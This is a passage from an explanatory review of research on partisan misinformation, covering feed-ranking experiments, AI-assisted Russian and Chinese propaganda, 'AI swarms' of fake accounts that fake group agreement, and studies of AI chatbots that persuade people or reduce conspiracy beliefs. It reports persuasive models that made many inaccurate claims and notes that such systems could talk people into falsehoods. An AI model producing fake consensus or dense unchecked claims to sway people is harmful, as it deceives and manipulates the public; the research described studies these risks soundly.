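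Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried stronger changes. They recruited 9,386 Americans and, for up to six months around the 2024 election, used a browser extension to change some people's Facebook, Reddit and Twitter feeds, leaving the others' unchanged for comparison. Some feeds favoured posts that both parties would value, for example, and others added news from reliable outlets. Together the changes narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, about as much as the gap usually widens in two and a half years. They did not affect how much people knew about the news.

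Stray and colleagues changed what users saw, but the participants were such a small part of the audience that a politician who benefited from attacking the other party still benefited. So the experiment can't show how many fewer false claims suppliers would make if platforms no longer rewarded hostility.

### What AI has changed so far

The best-measured case is DCWeekly, a website that BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers linked to a Russian-backed propaganda network in 2023. *Generative propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack of Clemson and colleagues, compares the site's output before and after its operators began using AI to help produce articles. After the change, the site published more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that output doubled and that the researchers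 examined nearly 23,000 articles. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones.

AI therefore made this propaganda cheaper without making it less convincing. But the people in the survey read the articles because researchers showed them, and outside a survey people may never see them. Cheaper production may also bring in new suppliers. An investigator at Alethea, a company that tracks disinformation, told Axios (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025) that AI had enabled many more firms to sell influence campaigns.

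Large view counts can be misleading. For weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a pro-Russian network posted AI-made videos in which celebrities such as Robert De Niro and Cher seemed to urge people not to vote for Democrats. According to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), some of the clips reached 200,000 views within an hour and then gained no more. Fake engagement had inflated the figures, and almost nobody liked or reposted the clips. Another Russian operation posted videos making baseless accusations of sexual assault against a Texas Democrat. One of its posts gained more than 1.3 million views, but a view count doesn't measure how many people watched a video or believed it.

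### False members and false agreement

Some suppliers pretend to belong to the group. Before the same elections, accounts probably linked to China posed as American voters on X and questioned the integrity of elections. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson, told the Associated Press that the network was "famously bad at mimicking real Americans". He thought it had no chance of changing any real political conversation but was better at harassing critics of Beijing in the Chinese diaspora (Tang, 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*).

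An earlier campaign also seems to have achieved little. In 2016 a Russian organisation ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. One per cent of users saw 70% of its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) mention this result in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, but think AI could remove some of the limits on such campaigns. They use "swarm" to mean a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, work together and adapt to how people respond. Their co-authors include Van Bavel as well as Pennycook and Rand, who disagree with him about how much partisan motives matter.

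They warn of false agreement. People judge what is normal in their group partly by what other members seem to think. Suppose 30 of the 100 members of an online forum accept a rumour, and someone adds 50 fake members who accept it too. Now 80 of 150 apparent members accept it, so a minority view looks like the majority view. By the social-identity account, real members then have more to gain by agreeing, and doubters have more reason to keep quiet.

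People have already tried this. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes Chinese operatives who used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party, and then an article claiming that the game had faced widespread backlash. The practice is older than AI. According to *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, people spread the "Stop the Steal" slogan about the 2020 election partly by posting the same message repeatedly, and repetition alone makes a claim seem truer.

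Experiments provide only indirect evidence that fake members can sway real ones. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents talked in pairs over 40 rounds until their group settled on a shared description. People were less willing to adopt wording from a partner they took to be an AI, but this reluctance weakened when the group contained many agents. The result is a reason for concern, but agreeing on a description doesn't involve loyalty to a group or the risk of losing friends.

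Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional and note that growing scepticism about unverified posts could limit them. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which considers African politics, also treats fake in-group members as an unmeasured possibility. It predicts that most campaigns will combine AI with local people, because effective operations still depend on local networks.

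### Does fitting the message to the person help?

If identity is what makes a claim appealing, an AI that knows a person's politics should be much better at persuading her. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to win them over on one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. (Rand worked on this study too.)

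Personalising the conversation added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. The researchers gave some versions of the AI the person's party, ideology, age and reasons for their opinion. Telling the AI to frame its argument around the listener's moral values worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

Models told to concentrate on information and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further gain of about 0.3 points. But when one of the most persuasive models followed the information instruction, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to invent information, and it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. So the false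 claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, rather than what persuades people. A model that supplied accurate facts in the same quantity could use the same method to correct false beliefs.

This favours the differential-knowledge explanation and counts against the idea that people accept only the reasons they want to hear. Combining the most persuasive methods moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points on average and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Part of that difference is unavoidable, since people who already agree have less room to move.

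However, the study tested a narrower question than the one Schroeder and colleagues raise, because the AI tried to persuade participants on its own, without making it seem that their whole group agreed. Most of the issues probably weren't tests of party loyalty either. The models also date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more persuasive. On the other hand, participants were paid volunteers who talked with the AI for nine minutes on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose such conversations in ordinary life.

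### Supply or demand?

People's limited attention reduces the effect of extra false stories. Suppose a partisan reads five false stories a week that suit her side, out of a thousand in circulation. If AI doubles the number in circulation, she still has time for only five. With more to choose from, she may find five that suit her better, so she might believe slightly more of what she reads, but she won't end up with twice as many false beliefs.

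Trust is a second limit. In Williams's market, members look for sources with a reputation for serving their side, and AI makes text easier to produce without making that reputation easier to earn. The network behind the celebrity videos put the logos of real news outlets on them, presumably to borrow the outlets' reputations. Fake accounts that took part in a community for months might earn its trust, so they are more worrying than a flood of articles.

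Extra supply probably matters most when a claim is new and the parties have not yet taken positions on it. The invented claims about the new vaccine frightened both Democrats and Republicans, so a supplier may not need existing demand for claims like these.

Researchers could test these views by showing people the same claim from a stranger, one apparent member of their party, or many apparent members, and paying them for accurate answers. If false agreement changes beliefs, people should accept a claim more often when more apparent members share it, even if it doesn't flatter the party. If demand limits what people believe, the number of members should matter little, and people should accept mainly claims they already like.

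Researchers could also repeat Osmundsen and colleagues' count of how often Twitter users linked to fake news sites, which they made before generative AI was widely available. If the share of such links has stayed flat while the supply of fake articles has grown, demand probably limited sharing. A rise would be harder to interpret, because the platform has since changed its owner, its rules and its users. Repeating the count would also be harder now, because Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023.

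## What makes it easier for a member to be accurate?

Nobody is likely to stop the supply of flattering falsehoods, so many researchers have looked for ways to change how members respond to them. Van Bavel and Pereira draw two suggestions from their formula, making accuracy matter more to people and finding other ways to meet the social needs that tie them to their party. Other researchers have tried changing what the group seems to approve of, or letting people discuss a claim where their friends can't see. So far, giving people detailed evidence has changed beliefs more than any of these approaches, but almost all the tests rely on what people say in surveys.

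### Reminders to be accurate

An accuracy prompt is a short reminder to think about whether news is true. In a typical experiment, researchers ask people to judge one headline, then ask whether they would share several others. The idea is that most people care about the truth but aren't thinking about it as they scroll. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* pools twenty such experiments and reports that prompts raised sharing discernment, the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines, by 72%. This can still be a small absolute increase, because the gap can be tiny to begin with, as it was in Gawronski and colleagues' experiment.

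In 2022 Rathje, Van Bavel, the Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden and others argued in a letter to a journal that accuracy prompts had "little to no effect" on American conservatives. Pennycook and Rand, whose work the letter criticised, disagreed. The two teams then analysed the same data together in a project that Martel led. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024) covers 70 analyses of 21 experiments with 27,828 people. Prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans in all 70, so the letter was too pessimistic. But in half of the analyses the effect was significantly weaker for Republicans than for Democrats.

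Accuracy prompts cut the sharing of false headlines by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats, according to Fleischman (2024), in *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides*. The research teams never agreed on whether the difference between the parties is real. Pennycook thinks any difference is too small to detect easily.

These figures come from what people said they would share. Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, measured what people did share after seeing accuracy reminders as advertisements. In an experiment with 33 million Facebook users, the reminder made those who had recently shared misinformation 2.6% less likely to share any in the next hour. If 1,000 of these users would have shared misinformation in that hour, about 974 would still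 have done so after the reminder. In a Twitter experiment with 75,763 users, similar reminders reduced the probability of sharing low-quality content by 3.7% to 6.3%. Such small effects could be worthwhile if the advertisements are cheap enough, but they suggest that most people who share false stories aren't just forgetting to think about accuracy. None of the other remedies below has a comparable test on real behaviour.

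A prompt makes people think about accuracy, but it doesn't make them value it more. In *Increasing accuracy motivations using moral reframing does not reduce Republicans' belief in false news*, Stagnaro, Pink and colleagues (2023) tried to make people value accuracy more by presenting it as a conservative virtue. They had 2,009 conservative Republicans read either a history of neckties or an essay called "Truth, an American Value", which quoted the Bible and argued that patriots put truth above their party. All participants then rated 20 political headlines on a four-point scale.

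People who read the essay on truth rated the importance of accuracy about 2 points higher on a 100-point scale, but they were no better at judging headlines. The gap between their ratings of true and false headlines was about 0.5 points, and the essay changed it by 0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.05.

Readers may have said they valued accuracy more only because they had just read an essay telling them to. Or they may have meant it but not known which headlines were false. A rise of 2 points is also too small to affect people's judgements much, even if valuing accuracy does make them better judges. So the experiment is stronger evidence against the essay's effectiveness than against the accuracy weight in Van Bavel and Pereira's formula. Money did improve judgements when Rathje and colleagues offered it, which suggests that a stronger motive can work.

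### Loosening the tie to the party

Van Bavel and Pereira also suggest making people need their party less. They say that if someone lacks company, a correction could first affirm that she belongs, or remind her of other groups she is part of. She would then have less to lose by admitting that her party is wrong. This is a reasonable inference from the formula, but it is only a proposal.

Political scientists have tested a related exercise, self-affirmation, in which people write about a value that matters to them. In experiments by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, it didn't consistently make people more willing to accept unwelcome facts. But self-affirmation bolsters a person's sense of her own worth, while Van Bavel and Pereira were writing about belonging. Spelman and colleagues came closer to addressing belonging by having people recall loyal acts, but they measured fear of rejection,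 not accuracy.

Making people dislike the other side less might also help, since Osmundsen and colleagues found that Twitter users who hated their opponents shared the most fake news. Anderson, Byles and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing affective polarization does not affect false news sharing or truth discernment*, tested this on 785 Americans who shared political news on social media. Each participant played two rounds of a money game with a supposed member of the other party. In each round, the other player chose how much to hand over, the researchers tripled it, and the participant decided how much to give back. The researchers had programmed the other player to hand over either $8 in both rounds or nothing in both, and to give the participant's party as the reason.

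Meeting a generous opponent rather than a stingy one narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale. That is about three times the change Stray and colleagues got from months of altered social media feeds, though Anderson and colleagues measured theirs within minutes. The generous opponent had no clear effect on sharing. People who had met that opponent were 0.12 points more willing to share false headlines and 0.11 points more willing to share true ones on a six-point scale, and both differences could be chance.

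Osmundsen and colleagues' correlation may therefore have another cause. For example, people who follow politics closely may both hate their opponents more and come across more fake news. But the experiment's two rounds of a game can't undo twenty years of dislike, and the 4.7-point change was only about 0.15 standard deviations. The experiment is good evidence that a small increase in goodwill doesn't stop people sharing falsehoods, but weak evidence about what would happen if they stopped hating each other.

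Anderson and colleagues also gave half of the participants an accuracy prompt. It raised sharing discernment by 0.14 points, but the effect was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The prompt seemed to work only on people with little desire to disrupt the political system. Those who most wanted to destroy it showed no improvement.

### Showing what other members think

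If members repeat a false claim because they think their group approves of it, it may help to show them that many in the group don't. Pretus, Javeed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Misleading count*, using simulated tweets in which leaders of a participant's own party made inaccurate claims. Some tweets showed how many people had marked them as misleading, beside the number of likes. The researchers told half of the participants that these people were fellow party members and the other half that they could be anyone. About 1,700 Americans and 800 Britons took part in three experiments.

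| What people saw with the post | Fall in the number of people likely to share it |
|---|---|
| Twitter's official warning, which blocked sharing | 34% |
| A count of party members who called it misleading | 25% |
| A count of any users who called it misleading | 12% |
| A question asking whether it was accurate | 5% (could be chance) |

In the third experiment, a count from party members worked even when it was only a fifth of the number of likes, but a count that small from general users had no clear effect. People who felt personally at one with their party or its leader responded at least as strongly as others. This is encouraging because Pretus's earlier study found that fact-check labels and accuracy prompts had no effect on such people in Spain.

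In Britain, it made no difference whether the count came from party members or from people in general. American Republicans and British Conservatives responded less to the count than their opponents did. The Conservatives' weaker response may have been partly because they already weren't inclined to share the posts, but Republicans still responded less after Pretus and colleagues matched the posts for appeal.

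A larger problem is that all the posts were inaccurate. A count that discourages people from sharing anything would look just as effective in this design as one that helps them tell true posts from false ones. The researchers also made up the counts. On a real platform, members would have to be willing to mark their own leaders' posts as misleading, and someone with enough fake accounts could make a true post look misleading.

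The experiments don't show why the count works. A Democrat who sees that 80 other Democrats have called a post misleading may worry about looking foolish in front of them, as the social-identity account predicts. Or she may trust their judgement, as Zhang and Rand's Democrats did when they rated non-political headlines. Pretus and colleagues didn't measure what participants thought their party approved of, and their interpretation includes both explanations.

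Duke's *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks* describes experiments she worked on with Reinero, Harris, Rathje and Van Bavel, in which the fact-checker belonged to either the participant's party or the other one. Corrections usually reduced belief in false claims, but party loyalty affected belief much more. Corrections sometimes strengthened belief in a claim, more often when they came from the other party. A member trying to persuade her own side therefore has an advantage over an outsider, but she is also the one who risks their disapproval.

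A trusted messenger can help even with a claim that has become a test of loyalty. *Prebunking and Credible Source Corrections Increase Election Credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2024) compared messages in which credible sources vouched for an election with "prebunking", which warns people about false claims before they meet them. Among American Republicans, 33% of those who saw neither message said that Biden had rightfully won in 2020, compared with 39% after prebunking and 44% after hearing from credible sources, according to Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025). In Brazil, prebunking seemed to work better than credible sources. These messages help a minority, since most of the Republicans who saw them still didn't say that Biden had won.

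### Conversations with an AI

Conversations with AI systems have produced the largest changes in belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons, and an AI model then argued against those reasons. Among 2,190 believers, the conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell. Participants said they would act differently, but the researchers didn't observe whether they did.

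People may find it easier to admit a mistake to an AI than to a friend, because the conversation is private and they don't risk losing face. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* and tested part of it. They had 955 participants talk to an AI, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and the label made no significant difference. In the expert group, 45% later described their partner in terms that showed they thought it was human, while 21% suspected an AI.

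Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected the AI label to work better for theories about COVID-19, where changing their minds might embarrass people more. Instead, belief fell less among people who knew they were talking to an AI (about 7 points) than among people who thought they were talking to a human (about 13 points). Participants also found the AI less neutral than the supposed human and more threatening to their self-image.

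The size of that difference is uncertain because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. People who see through a deception may be harder to persuade in general, and removing them from only one group would make the human label look more persuasive. The excluded people did not start with stronger or weaker beliefs, but they may still have been harder to persuade. Even so, neither experiment suggests that people change their minds because their partner is a machine.

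### Is it the privacy or the facts?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, took the treatment apart, changing one ingredient at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 believers had one of several versions of the conversation. The main ones were these:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
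| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI instructed to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the standard one. In a second experiment, with 903 people, the standard conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points. A single AI message tailored to the person's reasons reduced it by 11.8 points, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on having a conversation. A conversation about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, reduced it by 1.4 points.

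These comparisons could reliably detect only large differences. In the first experiment, the researchers could be fairly sure of noticing a difference only if changing the conversation removed more than half of the effect. So neutrality or a friendly tone could still matter somewhat.

The conversation without facts and the one about pets were as private as the others but had little effect, so privacy alone evidently doesn't change people's minds. But every version was private, even when Boissin's and Ballot's participants thought they were talking to a human. That human was a stranger, and the participants' friends never saw what they said. The experiments therefore can't show whether the same facts would work as well when participants are in front of people whose approval matters to them. To find out, researchers could tell some participants beforehand that members of their own party would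 see their final answer.

Beliefs may be somewhat harder to shift when friends share them. In the second experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants whether people close to them agreed with the theory. Among the quarter with the most agreement around them, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the unrelated one did, compared with 13.1 points for participants overall. The researchers couldn't distinguish an overall trend from chance, and their analysis leaned towards there being none, but the study is too small to rule one out.

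Many conspiracy theories also have little to do with the rivalry between parties. The most common topic in the 2024 experiments was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and a Democrat or a Republican can give up a theory about that without seeming disloyal. The claim that the 2020 election was stolen is a better test. *Dialogues on Democracy* describes two experiments in which an AI discussed election fraud with 1,802 Republicans who believed in it, tailoring its arguments to either their information or their values. The paper reports that such conversations reduced the false beliefs.

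In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026) gave 871 conservative Republicans a long course in the four days before the 2024 election. The study materials included pictures, notes and an AI tutor to explain them. Some participants had about 24 lessons on elections, which covered false fraud claims by both parties, and the rest learned about the three branches of government. The researchers rewarded both groups for learning the facts but told them they would earn nothing for changing their opinions.

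The election course raised confidence in the 2020 result by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 15.2 points among people who started out sceptical. The gain was still there two weeks later. People who learned more from the course changed their minds more, although they may have been more open to it from the start. Participants could probably guess what the researchers wanted them to say about elections, and the course on government doesn't fully solve that problem. But the effect is large for a claim so closely tied to Republican identity.

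Earlier attempts to restore Republicans' confidence in elections with brief corrections had mostly failed. Stagnaro and colleagues mention one in which fact-checks of Trump's claims about the 2020 election didn't raise confidence, and another in which people accepted that particular rumours about an Arizona race were false but still believed in widespread fraud. We would expect this if people had dozens of reasons for a belief and a correction removed only one. The results are harder to explain if loyalty made people reject any unwelcome evidence, because more evidence should then have made little difference.

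Rand worked on most of the studies that attribute the persuasion to facts, including this one, so it would be valuable for other teams to confirm the finding. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* points out that dense factual claims persuade people whether or not the claims are accurate, so an AI that can talk someone out of a conspiracy theory could probably talk them into one.

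### When the source seems to be on the other side

Identity may matter more once people decide that the AI is on their opponents' side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic claim that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. In the strongest version of this message, they also saw a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with either Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was likely to dislike.

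The conversation lowered agreement with the claim by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when people saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, when they saw the strongest one. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. People who had read the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison see as a sign that partisans were defending their side.

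That may be right, but anyone who has just heard that a source is slanted has a good reason to question it, whatever her politics. The warning worked about as well on weak partisans as on strong ones. It also worked whether or not the person's own party favoured the claim, although someone protecting her party should have resisted more when it did. Either way, almost three-quarters of the effect remained, and nobody in the conversation's audience could have punished the participant for changing her mind.

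Automated fact-checks usually give much less evidence than these conversations do, so people have to rely more on their opinion of the system. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) showed participants a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to a 50-year low. Participants then read an automated fact-check, according to which gun ownership hadn't changed. In two studies with 1,372 people, those who favoured gun control were more likely to keep believing the claim. In the second study, the researchers told some people that the system was right 67% of the time, roughly the accuracy participants expected of real systems, and others that it was right 97% of the time. Prior beliefs mattered less when people thought the system was highly accurate.

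This pattern may not be bias, because Tappin and colleagues' objection applies here too. Suppose that Anna and Ben, who have no political loyalties, think the gun claim 80% and 20% likely to be true. If a system that is right 67% of the time rates the claim false, then by Bayes's theorem Anna should still think it 66% likely, and Ben 11%. If the system is right 97% of the time, Anna should drop to 11% and Ben to below 1%. The more accurate system shrinks the gap between them from 55 percentage points to about 10, even though neither is partisan.

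Some of the resistance to automated fact-checks may be reasonable doubt about a mediocre tool. People will need some way to learn how accurate such a system is. Outside an experiment, nobody can expect both parties to believe it is right 97% of the time just because they are told so.
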